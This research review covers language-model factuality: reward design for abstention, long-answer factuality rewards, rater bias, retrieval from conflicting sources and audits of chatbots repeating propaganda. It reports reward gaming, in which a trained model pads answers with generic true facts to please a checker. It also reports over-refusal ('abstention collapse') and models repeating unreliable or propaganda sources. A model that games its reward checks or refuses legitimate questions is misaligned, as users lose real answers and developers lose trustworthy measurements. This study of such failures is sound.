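The result is more convincing because the final test used the same automatic checker as the external filter, which should have favoured that filter. But the internal filter had no clear advantage for Llama 2 on plots, where the two scored 59.2% and 59.1%.

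In biographies, the random filter accounted for about half of the total gain, so that part of the improvement did not depend on choosing true claims. Short training documents teach a model to write short answers, which contain fewer mistakes. The best training left Mistral's biographies with many fewer errors but also less information. They originally averaged 63.1 claims, about 19 of them correct. After training, they averaged 10.5 claims, about eight of them correct, and the model refused 29.3% of requests, up from 1.2%. The claims that only the internal filter kept tended to be less specific than those that only the external filter kept.

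Much of the gain carried over to other subjects. After training on biographies with the internal filter, Mistral's accuracy was 59.7% on plots and 53.6% on medical terms, well above where it started. Training on plots raised its accuracy on biographies to 68.6%, but the model then refused 44.5% of requests for biographies. The researchers conclude that factuality training generalises, although Llama 2 is a partial exception. After training on medical terms, it scored 46.4% on plots, slightly below its 47.4% with no further training.

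### A reward for "I don't know"

DPO usually trains on pairs of answers prepared in advance. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, and each answer receives a numerical reward. Developers can therefore set exactly how much more reward an admission of ignorance receives than a mistake.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a right answer +1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

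$$p-(1-p)=2p-1$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is more than one half. If "I don't know" also earned −1, guessing would never be worse than admitting ignorance, however unlikely the guess was to be right.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and compares their rewards. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. The model becomes more likely to give answers with a positive advantage. For the painter, assuming that Lyon is correct:

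| Sampled answers | Rewards if "I don't know" counts as wrong | Advantages | Rewards with three levels | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon, "I don't know", Geneva | +1, −1, −1 | +1.41, −0.71, −0.71 | +1, 0, −1 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| "I don't know", Geneva | −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | +1, −1 |
| Lyon, "I don't know" | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | +1, 0 | +1, −1 |

The second row shows that when the model can't find the right answer, only the three-level reward trains it to prefer "I don't know" to Geneva. The model doesn't learn to refuse everything because, as the last row shows, a right answer gets a higher reward than a refusal when the model can produce one.

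Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions, without letting it search for evidence. On average:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right, among questions it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| Reference answers, with "I don't know" for questions it couldn't answer | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
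| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

Training on reference answers made the model worse in every respect. The model in the third row refused nearly as often as the one trained with the three-level reward, but the answers it gave were no more reliable than before training. With the three-level reward, the model evidently learned something about which questions to refuse. Its wrong answers fell by more than half, and its right answers fell by about one percentage point. For Qwen2.5-7B, right answers fell further, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%.

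This balance can be unstable. *KARL* (2026) describes "abstention collapse", in which fixed rewards of this kind push a model towards refusing too often. Most of the groups that affect how often the model abstains contain only wrong answers and refusals, like the second row of the painter example, and in those groups refusals always get the higher reward.

If "I don't know" earns $a$ instead of 0, a model should answer only when $p$ is above $(1+a)/2$, so a reward of 0.5 sets the threshold at 75%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which is greater for a drug dose than for a pub quiz.

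### Rewards for long answers

Reinforcement learning that ignores factual accuracy can reduce it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compares two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, with similar models that don't. Search results supported 44.7% of the claims made by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% of those made by DeepSeek-V3. The figures were 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning models' training concentrated on mathematics and code.

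They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for accuracy in long answers. A faster version of the checker VeriScore counted the claims in each answer, $T$, and the number with support, $F$. The reward was

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,B$$

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise.

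The last term is there because an answer can be accurate, detailed and useless. In an early experiment, the model responded to a question about Leon Wildes by identifying him as an immigration lawyer, admitting that it had few details, and adding a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The checker gave this a high score. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of each term on six sets of questions:

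| Terms in the reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Judge prefers it to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
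| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward that produced the highest accuracy led the model to pad its answers with general truths, so the judge liked them least. That version would still have looked best on accuracy and detail alone. For their main model, Chen and colleagues rewarded accuracy and preference, with no separate term for detail. DPO reached almost the same accuracy, 67.8%, but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

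The size of the gain in truthfulness is less certain. No person checked the answers, and the final test used the original VeriScore, which follows the same procedure as the checker used in training. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, VeriScore accepted about half of all unsupported claims. A model could therefore raise its score by writing false claims of the kinds the checker tends to miss. Chen and colleagues tried to limit this by using different language models for training and testing.

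Other researchers have simplified the reward or prepared the evidence in advance. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), an answer receives a reward of 1 if retrieved evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise, so an answer with fifty correct claims and one mistake receives 0. A penalty for moving too far from the original model helps preserve its other abilities. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a checklist of facts prepared before training. It also rewards readability and format, and penalizes excessive length.

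### When the labels are wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that they teach a model what its raters believe or are able to check. Random mistakes by raters largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but shared beliefs don't. The standard model of human comparisons assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$, where $r$ is the reward that training assigns to each answer. If 70% of raters prefer the answer that gives Geneva, the best fit is

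$$r_{\text{Geneva}}-r_{\text{Lyon}}=\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85$$

This is frequency matching again, with raters in place of web pages. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the majority's preference. With the usual penalty for departing from the original model, the optimal policy multiplies that model's odds of Geneva over Lyon by $e^{0.85/\beta}$, which is about 4,800 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A 70% majority among raters can therefore make the model answer Geneva almost every time, even if Lyon is correct.

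Raters may also lack the knowledge to judge an answer. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google's contractors could once skip prompts far outside their expertise. Google reportedly told them in late 2024 to stop skipping such prompts and to rate the parts they understood. A rater without medical training could judge whether an answer about heart disease is clear, but a label based on clarity would reward a well-written mistake.

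Hiring experts should help with technical errors, and the small test by Lee and colleagues suggests that careful annotators do better than hurried ones. But experts are expensive, and each can judge only a small range of subjects. They also make mistakes on difficult claims, as the repeated revisions to *DeepFact*'s labels show. If a whole profession shares a false belief, hiring more of its members would make the labels more consistent but no more accurate.

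Another approach is to make the model show its evidence. OpenAI's WebGPT, for example, cited sources so that raters could check its claims. *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models* (Dunn, 2024) recommends that models cite several reliable sources and that raters consult one more that they find themselves. Dunn still expects extremely high accuracy to be hard to achieve in practice, even for simple claims.

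Citations let a rater with no special knowledge reject an invented claim, which is a real improvement on judging by plausibility. But they don't show whether the cited pages are right. If those pages and the rater's extra source had all copied the same mistake, a model would still be rewarded for repeating it.

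## Answering from web pages that disagree

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. In retrieval, software fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can then answer questions about this morning's news, or about facts too rare for it to have learned in training.

Retrieval also moves the problem of conflicting sources from training to answering. Training gradually combines every page in the corpus that names a painter's birthplace, whereas with retrieval a search engine picks a handful of pages and the model has to weigh them within one answer. The model can usually see where each page came from, which most training text doesn't show. But the sample is small, and the search engine doesn't choose it at random.

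### One question and four pages

Suppose a user asks for the birthplace of a little-known painter, and four pages mention it:

| Page | Birthplace | Origin of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A city archive's transcript of a baptism register | Geneva (correct) | The original record |
| A gallery's biography | Lyon | A mistake in an old catalogue |
| A travel blog | Lyon | Copied from the gallery |
| A chapter of a historical novel | Marseille | The novelist made it up |

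A search engine ranks the pages before the model receives any of them. The gallery's page is popular and matches the wording of the question, while few people link to the archive's transcript, so the model may never receive the correct page. Some sites also block AI tools. IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*, an analysis by a British think tank, found no trace of the BBC in ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to news queries. AI tools leave out sources that block access, according to the analysis.

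The model then has to read the pages, and it may not notice that the novel is fiction. Soon after Google released AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, some included advice to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, attribute this to joke posts on Reddit and articles in *The Onion* that the model took literally. A page's position can also matter, because moving a passage within a long prompt can change how well a model answers from it (Huang, 2026, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*).

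The next step is to weigh the pages. Two give Lyon and only one gives Geneva, so a simple count favors Lyon, although the blog adds no evidence beyond the gallery's. The model's training text may also have contained the same mistake, which would make the model more likely to answer Lyon.

Finally, the model can add a false claim as it writes. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Most of those claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. An answer can also be wrong when its citation is accurate, as it would be if the model answered Lyon and correctly linked to the gallery.

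### The SMeL Test

Ahdritz and Kleiman designed their test to measure how well models weigh sources. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, in the style of sources that ranged from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and the forum 4chan. No model could answer from memory, because none of the subjects existed. Each document came with a web address, and the prompt told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. There were three tasks:

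1. **Ignore a dubious source.** Only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, so the model should say that it doesn't know.
2. **Resolve a contradiction.** A reliable document and an unreliable one give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one.
3. **Leave out false material.** The model writes a summary from a reliable document and an unreliable one. Another model then checks whether the summary used the unreliable document's claim.

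These are the failure rates when 4chan was the unreliable source and, in the last two tasks, *Britannica* was the reliable one:

| Model | Ignore a dubious source | Resolve a contradiction | Leave out false material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

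Most of the models nearly always followed *Britannica* when it conflicted with 4chan, so they could evidently tell the two apart. They could also identify the better sources when asked. But when 4chan was the only source with an answer, four of the five models repeated that answer at least 90% of the time. Reddit was harder to keep out of summaries than 4chan. Even with *Britannica* available, Reddit's claims got into 57–68% of the summaries by the Google and OpenAI models.

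In one case, Gemini wrote at the start of its reasoning that a fan fiction page was not a factual source. It then drafted a sentence about grants for local projects, which only the fan fiction had mentioned, and included the fictional "Climate Resilience Grant Program" in its final summary.

The scoring is strict, since it counts "I don't know" as a failure. Ahdritz and Kleiman also used pairs of real news articles with conflicting details inserted, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Gemini failed on 24% of these pairs, but it answered "I don't know" on 22% and chose the unreliable article's detail on only about 2%. In the test with a single dubious source, an answer that began "According to an anonymous post" would presumably count as a failure too, although it would warn the reader. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

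### Credibility against repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much a source's name affects a model's choice between two claims. They gave 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organisation. The model first chose between the claims without knowing their sources, then chose again with a source attached to each. The measure of preference is

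$$SP = P(A\mid\text{sources named}) - P(A\mid\text{no sources named})$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability that the model gives to claim A. Both claims were equally plausible, and the researchers showed each pair in both orders.

Across the models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, followed by individual people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All of them tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

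Schuster and colleagues then set one government source against a claim from social media and varied how the prompt presented that claim:

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Two users, named above a single copy of the table | 6.2 points |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points |

When the table appeared twice, every model switched to the social media claim. The models therefore responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it, which is nearly the reverse of what they should do.

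Instructing the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. They also told it to consider credibility. In a test with a government source and an unattributed claim, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, and the model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

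Models do not always favour the sources they say they trust. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it showed when choosing between claims. Most models also seldom chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers added that option, although nothing in the prompt could settle the conflict. OLMo-2 32B gave it a probability of only 0.2%. Qwen2.5 32B was the most cautious, giving it 59.4% when no sources were named.

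These models had to pick an answer without writing out any reasoning, and in the SMeL Test, writing out reasoning helped a good deal when sources conflicted. Real websites also rarely repeat a claim in identical tables. Removing duplicates would have solved the problem in this experiment, but it is much harder when each site rewrites the claim.

### Hints from an unreliable source

A model might do better if someone told it exactly how reliable a source is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues tested this with small reasoning models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (October 2026). They added a hint to exam questions with four options, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)," and varied whether it came from a professor, the user's friend or the user's dog. They sampled up to 500 answers to each prompt to measure how far the hint changed the log-odds of the option it named.

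In one experiment, the prompt stated the accuracy of the predictor that gave the hint. Suppose the predictor is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. As with the accuracy score in truth discovery, the hint should change the log-odds of X by

$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

This is zero at 25% accuracy, where the predictor is only guessing, and negative below that. If a predictor is never right, we can rule out any answer it gives.

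Both models in this experiment, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, moved towards the named option even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 0%. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the log-odds, but it added only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma. The models could follow a plain denial, since they moved away from an option when a professor said that it was not the answer.

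Describing the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model reduced the shift to about 0.44, compared with at least 2 for the dog. A shift of 0.44 raises an option's probability from 25% to about 34%, and a shift of 2 raises it to about 71%. Guo and colleagues also put the professor's and dog's hints in a mock web page, as if the model had retrieved them. An explicit warning not to trust the page reduced the shift by one to two units but left it well above zero.

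Commercial assistants are far larger than these models, and Guo and colleagues did not have the resources to sample large models as many times. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that attaching a reliability score to a retrieved page will make a model use the page correctly.

### Data voids and propaganda networks

Models are most at risk of answering wrongly when a search returns nothing reliable. This can happen in a data void, where few pages cover the subject. Ferentinos and colleagues note that a breaking story can also be a data void if a group publishes heavily about it before reliable reports appear. They suggest flagging subjects discussed mostly on sites that few others link to.

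Breaking news may explain some of the variation in chatbots' error rates. In June 2025, when war broke out between Israel and Iran, NewsGuard found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.5% of the time, and noted that reliable information was often scarce or late. The rate fell to 20% the next month, which NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests may reflect fewer fast-moving stories. Two months are weak evidence, but according to NPR, a working paper by University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack also shows that AI tools give more inaccurate information when questionable sources abound and reliable ones are sparse.

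It is less clear whether propaganda networks can change answers through volume alone or only by filling such gaps. Some are clearly trying volume. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank, set up by an advertising firm with money from the Israeli government, that published more than half a million words in nine days. Its site carried about a hundred reports, 73 of them published within two days. This shows how easily someone can produce text for chatbots to find, but not whether the text changed any answers.

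An August 2025 test reported by Euronews (2025) gives more direct evidence about Russian networks. Six chatbots repeated a fabricated story that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, and several linked to sites in the Pravda network, a Russian operation that creates false news sites. This supports the view that such networks can reach users. But it also fits the explanation that propaganda succeeds by filling gaps, because few reliable outlets would have had reason to write about a remark that nobody made.

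Other evidence suggests that publishing many pages is not enough to get cited. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) examined more than 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems. About 9% went to news sources, and the systems rarely cited low-credibility ones. NPR found that, in most cases, chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results did. However, the rate can be low overall and still be high on the few subjects that a propaganda network targets.

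The evidence fits gap-filling better than volume, at least for live search. A thousand propaganda pages about a major war compete with a vast amount of reporting for a few places in the prompt, while ten pages about an invented quotation may have no competition. Volume could still matter where reliable coverage is missing, because repeated claims sway models. It could also matter in training, because frequency affects what a model learns. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing subjects with equal amounts of propaganda but different amounts of reliable coverage.

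### Audits of deployed assistants

NewsGuard has repeatedly tested chatbots with false claims from the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers January 2026. The US public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on a test in July 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots a much wider range of questions. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarises NewsGuard's September analysis in *Politico Magazine* of partisan websites that look like local newspapers.

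| Auditor | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | August 2024 | 10 chatbots | 18% of answers repeated a false claim |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | 10 chatbots | 35% repeated a false claim |
| NewsGuard | January 2026 | 11 chatbots, 10 false claims | More than 28% repeated a false claim |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | 4 chatbots, more than 3,100 questions | Nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error |
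| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | 6 chatbots, 30 questions | About three-quarters of answers debunked the false claim |
| NewsGuard, in *Politico Magazine* | September 2026 | 7 chatbots, 168 answers | 48.2% cited a partisan site |

These rates measure different things. NewsGuard chooses false claims that are spreading, so its figures describe how chatbots handle misinformation, not how often they are wrong in general. Forum AI counted any answer with even one factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI also found that 35% of answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled media. The *Politico* analysis counted citations, and an answer can cite a partisan site for a true statement. But the chatbots told the user that a site was partisan in only one of the 168 answers.

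The samples for individual chatbots can also be small. The Decoder lists NewsGuard's August 2025 rates for repeating false claims, from 10% for Claude to 56.67% for Inflection's chatbot. All the rates are consistent with 30 answers per chatbot. If that was the sample size, Claude repeated three false claims, and its true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 27%.

NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need help to judge those sources. This doesn't make its findings wrong, but independent replication would be stronger evidence than another audit by the same company. NPR's journalists reviewed the answers themselves, but their test is only partly independent because NewsGuard supplied the false claims and the fact checks.

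NPR's results were fairly encouraging. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot corrected the premise. Chatbots challenged false claims more often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so less often. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. That is a fair reason not to treat the figures as overall error rates, but data voids are most likely for rare questions.

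The UK charity Full Fact, which has no stake in ratings of news sites, reported in August 2026 that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims online, both before and after it had written about that content and those claims (Full Fact, 2026). Publishing a correction therefore does not guarantee that a chatbot will find or use it.

Full Fact has also begun a broader benchmark, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main misinformation associated with some of the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current, or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In these cases the retrieved page may be accurate about another time or place.

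### Comparing the remedies

Showing the disagreement would tell the user more than a single answer would. For the painter, a chatbot could say that a gallery gives Lyon but the baptism register gives Geneva. The warning has to be easy to find. In NPR's test, Meta AI wrongly said that a French magazine had published a story about Ukrainian soldiers, and mentioned doubts only in the sixth paragraph. Showing both sides can also make a fabricated story look like a real controversy, unless the answer explains the evidence for each side.

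Citing sources lets users check an answer but may do little to make it more accurate. In an experiment Huang describes, labeling each passage with its origin raised a system's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another, for an overall gain of 0.6. The *Politico* analysis shows another limit, since most readers cannot tell from a site's name who pays for it.

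**Tracing a claim to its first publisher** helps a system recognize repetition. Huang points out that several retrieved pages may derive from one article, so a system should group them before counting them as support. Detecting copying improved results in the bookstore study, which suggests that grouping could help here too. Tracing is harder for a live question because the system must find the original quickly and may not have access to it. Better evidence can help even without a full history of the claim, as Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports from tests of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked.

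Declining to answer prevents some errors but also withholds correct answers. Chatbots refused 31% of NewsGuard's prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, while false answers rose from 18% to 35%, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. NewsGuard partly blames the loss of refusals for the increase. Among the 69% of prompts that chatbots answered in 2024, about 26% of the answers were false. At that rate, answering every prompt would have raised false answers to 26%, not 35%. Live web search or a harder set of claims may account for the rest.

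The share of prompts that got a correct rebuttal also rose, from 51% to 65%, so users gained something from the change. A chatbot could keep more of that gain by refusing only when its search finds no reliable source. Microsoft took the cruder step of no longer showing Bing's AI summaries for the questions they failed in NPR's test.
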